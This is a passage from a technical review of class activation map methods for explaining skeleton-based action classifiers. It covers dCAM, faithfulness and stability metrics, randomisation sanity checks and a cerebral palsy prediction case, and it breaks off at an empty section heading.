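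Filtering each channel separately preserves the channel axis, but the network then has difficulty learning patterns that involve several channels, such as two hands rising together. Boniol and colleagues designed dCAM (dimension-wise class activation map) to preserve the channels and still let the network compare them.

### How dCAM works

For a series with D channels, the method has six steps:

1. Build an input with D rows. Each row contains all D channels, and each row shifts their order by one place, so every channel occupies every position exactly once.
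2. Train a network whose filters cover one whole row at a time and whose head has global average pooling.
3. To explain a series, put its channels in a random order, build the rows again, and compute the CAM map. Each row of this map scores one arrangement of the channels, not one channel.
4. For every channel and position, find the row in which the channel occupied that position, and record that row's scores over time.
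5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for k random orders, and average the records.
6. For each channel and time, calculate the variance of the averages across positions. Multiply it by the mean score of all channels and positions at that time.

The reasoning behind step 6 is that if a channel is irrelevant, its position should make little difference. Suppose there are three channels, and at one moment a row's score depends only on the position of the wrist channel. It is 1 if the wrist comes first, 5 if it comes second and 3 if it comes third. Averaging over all possible orders gives these values:

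| Channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean | Variance | dCAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 8 |
| Knee | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Head | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

All three means are equal, as they always are, because every channel occupies every position once. dCAM therefore has to use the variance. The knee and head still get some credit because their positions affect the average indirectly. For example, when the knee comes first, the wrist cannot. With 50 channels, this leftover credit would fall from a quarter of the wrist's score to 1/2,401 of it.

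Because dCAM uses the variance, which is never negative, it gives all channels at a given time scores with the same sign. dCAM therefore cannot show a wrist supporting a class while a knee counts against it at the same moment.

### How well dCAM finds the right channels

Boniol and colleagues hid short patterns in artificial series and measured how well each map located them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the easier task, only one class contained the patterns. In the harder task, both classes contained them, and the classes differed in whether the patterns occurred at the same time in two channels. The table compares dCAM with CAM on separately filtered channels, using one set of series and one type of network (ResNet). The last column gives the share of series that dCAM's network classified correctly in the harder task.

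| Channels | Easier task, separate channels | Easier task, dCAM | Harder task, separate channels | Harder task, dCAM | Network accuracy, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 56% |

Random scores would get about 0.02 with 10 channels and 0.002 with 100. Separate filtering was much better when each channel could be judged on its own, but useless when the classes differed only in timing between channels. dCAM handled both tasks with up to 20 channels. With more channels, its network mostly failed to learn the harder timing task, so the maps had little learned information to show. Results were better on a second set of series, with a score of 0.34 at 60 channels. A Kinect skeleton has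 75 coordinates, which is in the range where these tests give the least reason to trust the maps.

To check a map without knowing the correct one, Boniol and colleagues count how many of the random orders in step 3 the network still classifies correctly. These orders should not change the predicted class. In their tests, a low share of correct classifications usually meant a poor map, but a high share did not guarantee a good one.

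In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues independently tested dCAM on pose data. They used OpenPose recordings of 56 people doing the military press, an overhead weightlifting exercise, either normally or with one of three errors. The eight channels were the heights of both shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. Exercise experts ranked the elbows as most informative, followed by the wrists, shoulders and hips. dCAM ranked the hips first and the wrists second.

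Classifiers that used only one channel were 59% to 60% accurate with an elbow and 36% to 39% accurate with a hip, which broadly matches the experts' view. SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among input features, also ranked the hips last. In a test that altered the highlighted parts of the data and measured how much accuracy other classifiers lost, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and random scores 0.07. On accelerometer recordings of jumps, however, random scores got 0.99 and dCAM only 0.39.

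These results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that dCAM misrepresented its own network. SHAP explained a different classifier, ROCKET, which also produced the single-channel accuracies and was one of the three classifiers in the test. One of the errors was arching the back, which the hips might help reveal in combination with other joints. dCAM's network, which was 79% accurate, may therefore have relied on the hips. Altering the hip channels and rerunning that network would have tested this directly.

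### What dCAM costs

The shifted rows multiply the size of the input by D. For a 300-frame Kinect clip with 75 coordinates, the input grows from 22,500 numbers to about 1.7 million. Each explanation also requires k runs of the network, and Boniol and colleagues used k = 100. By their complexity formulas, the convolutions for one explanation would take about 7,500 times (100 × 75) as much computation as one run of an ordinary network with the same filters.

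dCAM's running time can still be manageable. On the exercise data, with 200 orders per clip, Serramazza and colleagues needed 15 minutes for dCAM and 24 hours for SHAP. Training is slower per pass through the data, but Boniol and colleagues found that it needed fewer passes, so total training times were similar.

dCAM didn't reduce accuracy much either. Over 23 public datasets, the dCAM version of ResNet averaged 79.3% and the ordinary version 76.6%. For InceptionTime, another network, the averages were 72.3% with dCAM and 73.5% without. The main practical drawback is that dCAM requires a network trained on the shifted rows, so it cannot explain an existing pose classifier.

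### When the order of the joints changes the map

Networks that treat a skeleton as an image are sensitive to the order of the image's rows. Silva, Soares and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Skeleton Driven Action Recognition Using an Image-Based Spatial-Temporal Representation*. They recorded 32 children performing nine actions, such as clapping, rocking and covering their ears. Each clip became an image with 15 rows for the joints and 32 columns for the frames.

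The standard order listed the left arm, right arm, torso, left leg and right leg. Silva and colleagues compared it with five other orders of these body parts and four random orders of the joints, training a network 20 times for each order. The standard order was the most accurate on the test children, at 92.4%. With one random order, accuracy at recognizing ear covering fell from 93.2% to 83.2%.

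They also showed CAMs for two actions. For a clip of a child covering their ears, the network with the standard order was correct, and its map highlighted the upper part of the image, which holds the arms. The network with the random order predicted clapping, and its map was spread across the image. For a clip of rocking, both networks were correct and their maps highlighted roughly the same region. But the rows in that region belonged to different joints in the two orders, so similar maps pointed to different parts of the body.

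The accuracy results are solid because they rest on 20 training runs per order. The maps are weaker evidence because they come from single clips, and the networks also differed in their random starting weights. Comparing maps from two networks trained with the same order would have shown how much of the difference was due to the order.

The network's design is another reason to distrust the row labels. Two pooling layers reduce the 15 rows to three or four, so each row of the CAM map stands for several joints. Together with the six convolutions, they give each cell a receptive field of 32 × 32 pixels, so a cell in any row can draw on all 15 joints. Stretching the map back to 15 rows blends the scores of neighbouring rows, which may belong to different limbs.

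Preparing the image also mixes joints. Silva and colleagues rescaled all the coordinates in a clip using their overall minimum and maximum. If the tracker misplaces an ankle far outside the body in one frame, the range widens and the values of every other joint change throughout the clip.

Anyone comparing maps from different joint orders should first convert the rows back to joint names. A stronger test would be to train networks with several orders and keep only the joints that stand out in every map.

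### Averaging hides brief events

Most studies reduce a map to a few numbers. Averaging over time is the natural choice for CAM, because the joints' averages account for the logit. But averaging can hide a short, decisive movement. Suppose the wrist scores 10 at three of the 75 time positions and 0 at the rest, while the hip scores 0.5 throughout. The wrist then averages 0.4, which ranks it below the hip at 0.5.

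Ranking the hip first correctly describes total contribution, but it would mislead a clinician who wanted to know whether any single movement stood out. Reporting the maximum and when it occurred, alongside the average, would show both.

### Counting the top joint discards the margins

Chun and colleagues used networks to rate toddlers climbing stairs, descending stairs, throwing a ball and standing on one foot. To summarise the Grad-CAM maps, they took the highest-scoring joint in each frame and counted how often it belonged to the head, each arm or each leg.

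This method counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Suppose the knee scores 0.30 and the wrist 0.29 in each of 60 frames, and the knee scores 0.1 and the wrist 0.9 in each of the other 20. The knee wins the count by 60 to 20, but its total score is only 20, while the wrist's is 35.4.

Groups with more joints are also more likely to contain the highest-scoring joint by chance. In the usual 17-joint layout, the head has five joints (the nose, eyes and ears), while each arm and leg has three. If the highest-scoring joint were random, it would be in the head in 29% of frames and in each limb in 18%. Frames in which every score is zero also usually count toward the head, because common software breaks ties by choosing the first joint in the list, which is usually the nose.

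The full maps in Chun and colleagues are more informative. When one child fell while climbing the stairs and grabbed a step, the scores for the arms and head rose. In a climb with the top rating, the legs scored high throughout. These patterns are plausible, but Chun and colleagues also suggest that the scores identify which body parts are "more deficient" in a child. A high score means that cells with that label contributed to the network's rating, which is not a measure of how well the child moved that part of the body.

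### Scaling can make a flat map look peaked

Most software rescales each map before colouring it. A common rule subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the scores always run from 0 to 1.

| | Wrist | Elbow | Hip | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked map | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly flat map | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.05 | 5 |
| Either map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
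| Nearly flat map, divided by its maximum | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The first two maps become identical, although the wrist dominates one and barely stands out in the other. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting anything preserves this difference. But as Kim and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to the maps of all classes changes the scaled map, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. For example, adding 20 to every score in the peaked map gives 28, 22, 21 and 20. Dividing these by their maximum gives 1, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.71, so the peak almost disappears.

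A difference map between two classes removes the constant. Drawing all the difference maps on one fixed scale then makes a weak map look weak. A fixed scale also matters when averaging over many clips, because if each map is rescaled to a maximum of 1, a clip with hardly any evidence affects the average as much as one with a lot.

Nearly flat results occur in practice. Nishida and Ishiguro used entropy, which is highest when every frame is equally important, to measure how evenly importance was spread over the 64 frames their emotion classifier received. The entropy was 98.7% of its maximum, equivalent to an even spread over about 61 frames. Rescaling such a result to run from 0 to 1 would still give one frame full brightness.

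The result may not apply to Grad-CAM, because Nishida and Ishiguro do not define how they calculate "gradient temporal saliency". They cite Grad-CAM only as an example of gradient-based methods. The classifier was also weak. Its macro-F1, which weights the 12 emotions equally, was 30%, where chance is about 8%, so a flat profile might partly reflect how little it had learned.

High entropy doesn't rule out a peak in the frame scores. One frame could hold 7% of the total importance, almost five times as much as each of the others, and the entropy would still be 98.7%. Nishida and Ishiguro therefore had good reason to add a second test, comparing the classifier's performance when the most important frames were masked first with its performance when the least important were masked first. The difference was only 0.002, compared with 0.124 for the same test on body parts. This supports their conclusion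 that the frame scores did not identify moments the classifier depended on.

The full grid of joints and frames showed more structure than the averages. For surprise, it showed a brief burst of high scores at particular joints, which averaging over all joints had flattened. The head scored highest for all 12 emotions, so a summary that kept only the top body part would have been the same for every emotion.

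## Testing a map: perturbation, stability and randomised models

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, trained video networks to identify 120 professional basketball players from clips of their free throws. Some networks received footage of the player without the background, others a silhouette, and others a drawn skeleton. CAM maps for the footage highlighted faces and jerseys. For the silhouettes, the highlighted area moved from the back and legs to the arms as the shot progressed, which looks like evidence that the network had learned how each player shoots.

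Lei and colleagues nevertheless treat these maps only as supporting evidence. Their main evidence is a second experiment, in which each player wore a different jersey in the test clips than in the training clips. For one network design, accuracy on footage fell from 98.6% in the ordinary test to 5.3% in the new one, while accuracy on skeletons fell only from 97.8% to 94.0%. The drop on footage is enough, without the maps, to show that the footage network relied on appearance.

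They also count a highlighted region as a possible cue only if it is stable across clips of the same player, differs between players, and matches a visible part of the shot. These three conditions are sensible, but a program that marked the fastest-moving part of the body would probably meet them all without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a similar problem with photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An edge detector, which has no access to the classifier, produced pictures that closely resembled some saliency maps.

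About one in three of some 300 papers proposing explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence, according to a count cited in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can instead test a map by changing the input and measuring the output, changing the input and measuring the map, or changing the model and measuring the map.

### Prediction gaps

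If a map is faithful, changing the joints it ranks highest should affect the prediction more than changing the others. The occlusion test by Selvaraju and colleagues (0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM) was an early use of this idea. For skeletons, researchers have used two measures from a benchmark for tabular data, which Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) introduced in *OpenXAI*. They are the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU):

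PGI(k) = average of |f(X) − f(X′)| when the k top-ranked joints change

PGU(k) = average of |f(X) − f(X′)| when all the other joints change

Here X is the original clip, X′ is a changed copy, and f is the predicted probability. Suppose the predicted probability of drinking is 0.79 and a map ranks the right wrist first. If moving the wrist in two random directions gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.83, the changes are 0.10 and 0.04, and PGI(1) is their mean, 0.07. A good map should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

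Both measures ignore the direction of the change, but a signed CAM map does not. A joint that counts strongly against the class ranks last in the map, although moving it may change the probability a great deal. Ranking joints by the absolute size of their scores would avoid this mismatch.

Neither measure has a natural threshold for a good result, so researchers compare each map with a baseline that gives every joint a random score. A map that contains information about the model should have a higher PGI and a lower PGU than this baseline.

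PGI and PGU can disagree about which of two maps is better, especially when the model has more than one source of the same evidence. Suppose a clapping classifier needs only one working wrist and also makes slight use of the hip:

| Joints changed | Probability of clapping | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | – |
| Left wrist | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hip | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right wrist and hip | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both wrists | 0.3 | 0.6 |

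A map that ranks the left wrist first has a PGI(1) of 0 and a PGU(1) of 0.1. A map that ranks the hip first has a PGI(1) of 0.1 and a PGU(1) of 0.6. The hip map is therefore better by PGI but worse by PGU.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common faithfulness measures. They argue for choosing the measure according to the claim the explanation is meant to support. PGI suits the claim that changing the highlighted joints would change the prediction, and PGU suits the claim that the remaining joints hardly matter.

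### Measures of stability

Stability tests also change the input, but they measure how much the map changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed three measures. The first is relative input stability (RIS):

RIS = maximum over X′ of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(X − X′)/X‖

Here e and e′ are the maps for X and X′. The divisions inside the bars are done element by element, and the bars give the overall size of the result. The maximum is taken over small changes to X that leave the predicted class the same, and a small constant replaces any denominator too close to zero. Despite the measure's name, a high value means the map is unstable.

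Relative output stability (ROS) and relative representation stability (RRS) have the same numerator, the change in the map, but ROS divides it by the change in the model's output and RRS by the change in its internal representation. Agarwal and colleagues use these denominators because two nearly identical inputs can activate different parts of a network, and a faithful map should then change too.

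Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen, who applied these measures to skeletons, used different denominators for ROS and RRS:

| Measure | Original denominator | Denominator in the skeleton study |
|---|---|---|
| RIS | Relative change in the input | The same, calculated separately for joint, velocity and bone inputs |
| ROS | Change in the logits | Relative change in the probability |
| RRS | Relative change in a hidden layer | Relative change in the logits |

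RRS in the skeleton study is therefore closer to the original ROS than to the original RRS, so results from different papers may not be comparable even when the metrics have the same name.

Because the shared numerator uses relative changes, the result can depend mostly on the lowest-scoring joints, which a reader would ignore. A joint whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200%, while one that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has changed by 12.5%. If the software has rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1, at least one score is exactly zero and its relative change is undefined, so the code needs a special rule for it.

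### CAM and Grad-CAM on NTU RGB+D 60

Pellano and colleagues tested CAM, Grad-CAM and random scores on EfficientGCN-B4, a graph network that is 92.1% accurate on the dataset's cross-subject test. They first chose "writing", the class with the most errors (174 of 272 clips correct), and "jumping up", the class with the fewest (275 of 276). They then added "checking a watch" (253 of 276) and "clapping" (221 of 273).

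For each clip, they averaged the scores over all frames, ranked the 25 joints, and moved the top k joints by a fixed distance in random directions. Each joint kept the same offset throughout the clip. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) describes the usual method for tabular data, which adds independent noise to every chosen number and would make the joints jitter. They repeated this 50 times per clip at distances from 2.5 to 80 centimetres, and summarised the results for k = 1 to 25 as the area under a curve. With k in steps of one, dividing the area by 24 gives the average change in probability.

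| Class | Shift (cm) | PGI, CAM | PGI, random | PGU, CAM | PGU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.5 | 2.080 | 2.190 | 1.507 | 1.831 |
| | 20 | 5.722 | 6.173 | 5.294 | 6.357 |
| | 80 | 15.059 | 14.989 | 10.787 | 13.253 |
| Jumping up | 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | 20 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| | 80 | 2.281 | 5.474 | 0.938 | 1.149 |
| Checking a watch | 2.5 | 0.530 | 0.516 | 0.275 | 0.402 |
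| | 20 | 13.318 | 11.434 | 2.366 | 6.970 |
| | 80 | 21.380 | 20.176 | 10.536 | 19.286 |
| Clapping | 2.5 | 1.446 | 1.279 | 0.834 | 1.340 |
| | 20 | 10.697 | 9.807 | 6.490 | 9.956 |
| | 80 | 14.963 | 16.093 | 9.610 | 13.919 |

Grad-CAM does not need separate columns because its PGI and PGU values were identical to CAM's. Its stability values differed only in the last few digits, as expected for a classifier with a pooled linear head. The Grad-CAM results therefore added no independent evidence, although each full table of results took about 165 hours to compute on four graphics processors.

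Across the four classes and six distances, CAM had a higher PGI than random scores in 12 of the 24 comparisons, a lower PGI in 10, and the same PGI in two. For the writing class, random scores had the higher PGI at every distance except 80 centimetres. Pellano and colleagues write that the results for jumping up matched expectations at large distances, but their table shows a much higher PGI for random scores at 80 centimetres.

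Most of these differences are small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions are checking a watch at 10 and 20 centimetres, where CAM did better, and jumping up at 80 centimetres, where random scores did better. Where the ranges overlap, a small difference is weak evidence that one method is better, but the overlap does not prove that the two are equally good, particularly since both used the same clips.

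CAM did better on PGU. It beat random scores for writing, checking a watch and clapping at all six distances. Across all four classes, the ranges are clearly separate in 14 of the 24 comparisons, and CAM did better in all 14. So the joints that CAM ranked low tended to matter less than randomly chosen joints. Pellano and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness measures are unreliable for this model fits their PGI results much better than their PGU results.

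### A problem with the random baseline

The random baseline gives unexpected scores. If every clip had its own random ranking, PGI would come from changing 1 to 25 randomly chosen joints, and PGU from changing 24 down to 0. The two areas would cover almost the same set of cases, so PGI could exceed PGU by at most about 1. But for checking a watch at 40 centimetres, the baseline's PGI was 17.962 and its PGU was 12.742, a gap of 5.22. For jumping up at 80 centimetres, the gap was 4.3.

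One possible explanation is that the software reused a random seed and so gave many clips the same ranking. The baseline would then be one arbitrary list of joints, which could beat CAM by luck. The code may also have computed the two measures in a way that isn't clear from the formulas. Drawing 100 random rankings for each clip and reporting how many CAM beats would prevent a single lucky ranking from deciding the result.

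Including every k up to 25 also makes the summary less sensitive. Any two sets of 20 joints out of 25 share at least 15, and at k = 25 every method moves the whole skeleton. Small values of k, where the rankings can differ most, make up only part of the area.

### When the output barely moves

Pellano and colleagues attribute the weak PGI results to how little the model's output often changed. This is clearly true for jumping up. At 20 centimetres, the average change in probability was at most about 0.0005, so there was almost no change for PGI to measure. Designers want a network to tolerate small tracking errors, and a low PGI for such a network doesn't mean that the map is wrong.

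Part of the problem is that PGI uses probabilities. Suppose the logit for jumping up is 10 higher than its only rival's, and changing a joint reduces that difference to 7. The probability of jumping up falls by only 0.0009. If the difference had started at 1, the same reduction of 3 would have lowered the probability by 0.61. A prediction gap based on the log-odds would be 3 in both cases.

The stability results suggest that the logits changed even when the probabilities barely did. For random scores on jumping up, ROS was 93 million at 2.5 centimetres because it divides by the change in probability, which was tiny. RRS, which uses the logits in this study, was only 5,009. It fell to 419 at 80 centimetres, which suggests that the relative change in the logits had grown about twelvefold. Repeating the PGI test with log-odds could therefore reveal differences between maps that are not visible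 in the probabilities.

For writing, the average change in probability was already about 0.09 at 2.5 centimetres and 0.24 at 20 centimetres, so a small change in output cannot explain why CAM did no better than random scores on PGI. Redundant joints could produce this pattern of an ordinary PGI with a good PGU, as in the clapping example. The map may also have attributed evidence from the hand to the wrist, in which case shifting the wrist would leave that evidence intact. The study doesn't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the maps are unfaithful for writing.

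### Is stability more dependable?

Both CAM and Grad-CAM were more stable than random scores on every measure, in every class and at every distance. Pellano and colleagues conclude that stability is the more dependable kind of test. The RIS values for the joint inputs of jumping up show why this comparison is so one-sided:

| Shift (cm) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
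| CAM | 38.8 | 35.6 | 29.7 | 22.3 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Random scores | 1,233 | 620 | 312 | 157 | 78 | 35 |

The random value roughly halves each time the distance doubles, as we should expect if the software draws new random scores for every changed clip. The difference between two random maps has the same typical size however far the joints have moved, so only the denominator grows. The baseline is unstable by construction, and almost any method that calculates its scores smoothly from the input would beat it.

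A baseline that draws random scores once per clip and reuses them would give the opposite result. Its map would never change, so its RIS, ROS and RRS would all be zero, a perfect score, even though the map would contain no information about the model. The same is true of a map that always highlights the right hand.

Rawal and colleagues give the general principle that a good measure should not always prefer an unchanged explanation when the input changes, which rules out using stability alone. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a narrower definition that partly meets this objection, in which a stable explanation changes little after minor variations in unimportant features. Applying this definition requires knowing which features are unimportant, which is part of what the map is supposed to reveal.

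Stability can still help show whether ordinary tracking errors would change what a reader sees. Dividing CAM's RIS by the random value gives a rough answer. At 2.5 centimetres, the CAM map for jumping up changed about 3% as much as a new random map would, while the map for writing changed about 14% as much. At 80 centimetres, these figures rose to 33% and 44%. Small tracking errors therefore did not change the maps much, though they affected writing more. A direct measure, such as how often the top joint changes, would be easier to interpret.

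The output-based results are weaker evidence. At 80 centimetres, ROS for random scores on writing was 978,432 ± 1,211,946. A measure that divides by a number close to zero can produce almost any value, so we can't infer much about CAM's quality from its lower score.

### Realistic shifts and impossible bodies

Masking sets a joint's coordinates to zero, a change large enough to avoid the problem of an output that barely moves. But Pellano and colleagues object to its use in Das and Ortega's earlier Grad-CAM study because masking can distort the body, and the network may then respond to the strange shape rather than to the loss of information.

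The smallest joint shifts used by Pellano and colleagues are within the Kinect's tracking error, which is 1 to 7 centimetres when measured against Vicon, a more accurate motion-capture system. They called the shifts "biomechanically correct" in a preprint, but in the journal version they claimed only that small shifts fall within the sensor's tolerance. The later claim is safer because moving joints independently changes bone lengths. If each joint moves 2.5 centimetres, a bone can become up to 5 centimetres longer or shorter. If each moves 80 centimetres, an elbow normally 30 centimetres from the shoulder can end up 1.9 metres away.

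The large shifts are therefore as unnatural as masking, while the small ones may not affect the prediction. Random scores beat CAM on PGI most clearly for jumping up at 80 centimetres, but that result is hard to interpret, partly because the shift is so unnatural. CAM may have chosen the wrong joints, or the network may simply respond differently to bodies that could not exist.

A constant offset also leaves much of the movement intact. A wrist that rises by 40 centimetres still rises by 40 centimetres after its whole path shifts to the left. The offset cancels in the velocity inputs, except possibly where the clip meets padding. For an action such as jumping up, the test changes the pose but hardly changes the up-and-down movement of the whole body that defines the action.

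Other changes could remove movement while keeping the pose anatomically possible. For instance, a researcher could hold the elbow at its starting angle and recalculate the wrist and hand positions so that every bone keeps its length. This changes several joints together, so it tests the whole forearm instead of the wrist alone. The map may not support a more precise test, because the last layer of a graph network mixes information so widely across neighbouring joints.

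Smoothing a joint's path over time is a milder perturbation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) similarly replaced covered regions of photographs with blurred copies to keep the images closer to natural ones. On a skeleton, smoothing would remove a quick wave of the hand but keep the hand near the body. It could still alter bone lengths slightly, and it would have little effect on slow actions.

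Rawal and colleagues argue that PGI and PGU give better scores to explanation methods that make the same kind of artificial changes to inputs, and that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs shouldn't affect how we judge an explanation of its output on a real one. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real examples and measures how well the highlighted features alone predict the model's output. If a map for a pose classifier highlights the right arm, this could mean finding clips with similar right-arm movements and checking whether the model gives them the same class.

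AXE has a different weakness, because a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. In clapping, the left and right wrists move together, so either one predicts the output even if the model relies only on the right. AXE was also designed for tabular data with far fewer numbers than a pose sequence. It would be most useful alongside a test that changes the joints, because only such a test can separate the effects of two wrists that always move together.

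The same trade-off arises in clinical work, where *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (2025) evaluates explanations by perturbing infants' movements.

### Randomising the model

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones in steps, from the output back to the input, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. They ran the test on Inception v3, an image network, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks.

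Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels but keeps only the positive ones, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a training set with shuffled labels. Grad-CAM's maps changed again, becoming more disconnected.

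Grad-CAM passed less clearly on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness in two images. By this measure, it was among the three methods whose maps changed least. The other two, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the check overall. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them score as similar on SSIM.

A useless map can pass the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of unrelated random noise get nearly the best possible result when similarity is measured with SSIM, because two such maps have nothing in common. Random joint scores, redrawn each time, would pass for the same reason. They would fail every stability test, because those tests favour maps that don't change at all, while the randomisation check favours maps that change completely.

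A faithful map may also stay partly the same after randomisation. If the early layers do not respond to a motionless foot, no later weights can make the foot matter, so it should stay dim when those weights change. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left many of its logits close to their original pattern, because skip connections carried information around that layer. ST-GCN has similar connections, so a map that hardly changes when one of the model's layers is randomised may still be correct.

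If only the head of a skeleton network is randomised, using weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average rank correlation between the random and trained CAM maps must be zero. This is because each random head is as likely as the same head with all its signs reversed, which produces the same map with the ranking reversed. CAM therefore passes this version of the check whatever the network has learned, and so does Grad-CAM if the software keeps negative scores.

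The result changes if the map shows absolute scores. In the earlier two-joint example, the feature maps had values of 4 and 0 for the wrist in frame 1, and 2 and 6 for the knee in frame 2. If the two new weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the knee in frame 2 has the largest absolute score about 65% of the time. It stands out because its activations are large, even though the head has learned nothing. A check on absolute scores could reveal this dependence on strong activations, which the average signed correlation would hide.

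The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared maps from trained and random networks. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs, many of which have a single prominent object that both trained and random networks respond to.

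Different tests can give sharply different results for the same method. Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.261 in the occlusion test by Selvaraju and colleagues, slightly above plain Grad-CAM's, but it failed the randomisation check. Similarly, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than several gradient methods in the randomisation check but beat them in an occlusion test. The results can differ because occlusion tests measure how well a map agrees with changes in the output, while randomisation checks measure how much the map depends on the model's weights.

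Passing the randomisation test does not show that every highlighted joint matters. Grad-CAM passed on ordinary image networks, but in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network it highlighted animals that could not affect the output. A Grad-CAM map can depend on the trained weights and still attribute part of the output to the wrong region.

Randomised models could also provide a better baseline for the other tests. A researcher could compute CAM maps with many random heads, rank the joints by absolute score, and measure PGI, PGU and stability for those rankings on the trained model. Unlike random scores that are redrawn each time, these maps vary smoothly with the input and favour strongly active joints. If the trained map did no better than these maps, its apparent success would come from the activations rather than the class weights.

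## A worked case: explaining cerebral palsy predictions from infant movement

Doctors usually diagnose cerebral palsy when a child is between one and two years old, but a trained observer can often recognise a high risk at about three months. The observer watches a video of the infant lying on its back and looks for fidgety movements, which are small, varied movements of the whole body, because their absence is a warning sign. This method, the general movements assessment (GMA), requires training and regular practice, which has limited its use. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict the later diagnosis from a pose sequence instead.

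Lars Adde, one of the developers, has set up a company to bring the method into hospitals. *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that the company had a mock-up, was looking for investors and still needed regulatory approval, which partly depends on explaining how the software reaches its decisions. *Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy* (Adde, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface meant to give clinicians such explanations.

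### Seventy networks and one risk score

A motion tracker finds 19 joints in each video frame, covering the head, trunk, arms and legs but not the fingers or toes. The software resamples the sequence to 30 frames a second and smooths it. It then subtracts the same point, the infant's median pelvis position, from every frame, because centring each frame separately can create false movement. Each five-second window holds 150 frames × 19 joints × 2 coordinates = 5,700 numbers. The software calculates three inputs from these numbers: positions, velocities, and each joint's position relative to its neighbour.

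An automatic search selected ten graph network designs. Groos and colleagues trained each design seven times on different parts of the data, which gave 70 networks. Each network ends in a softmax and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. The median of the 70 outputs is the risk for each window, and the median over all of an infant's windows is the risk for that infant.

With a decision threshold of 0.35, the model identified 15 of the 21 test infants who had cerebral palsy (a sensitivity of 71.4%) and correctly classified 111 of the 118 who did not (a specificity of 94.1%). Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 47.8% to 88.7%. Trained observers using the GMA had a sensitivity of 70.0% and a specificity of 88.7% on nearly the same infants. Groos and colleagues drew the training and test infants at random from the same four earlier studies, so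 although they call this an external validation, it doesn't show how the model would perform at a new hospital.

### What a median map leaves out

To explain a window, researchers compute a map for each of the 70 networks and take the median score for each joint. The result no longer accounts for the model's output, as three invented networks show:

| | Arm | Leg | Head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
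| Network A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Network C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A median map favours joints that are highlighted for most of the networks. Every network has strong evidence for cerebral palsy, but at different joints, so the median map is blank.

With a two-class softmax, adding the same values to both classes' weights can also change a map without changing any prediction. In their supplement, Groos and colleagues list the training settings in detail but mention no weight decay. If they used none, the average of the two classes' weights stayed at its random starting value, which left a pattern in each map. Combining 70 networks should cancel some of this pattern, and subtracting the map for no cerebral palsy from the map for cerebral palsy would remove it completely.

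The maps also seem to omit evidence against cerebral palsy. One printed example has a Grad-CAM score of exactly 0 for seven of the 19 joints. The most likely reason is that the software replaced negative scores with zero in most of the networks.

### Testing the maps with small shifts

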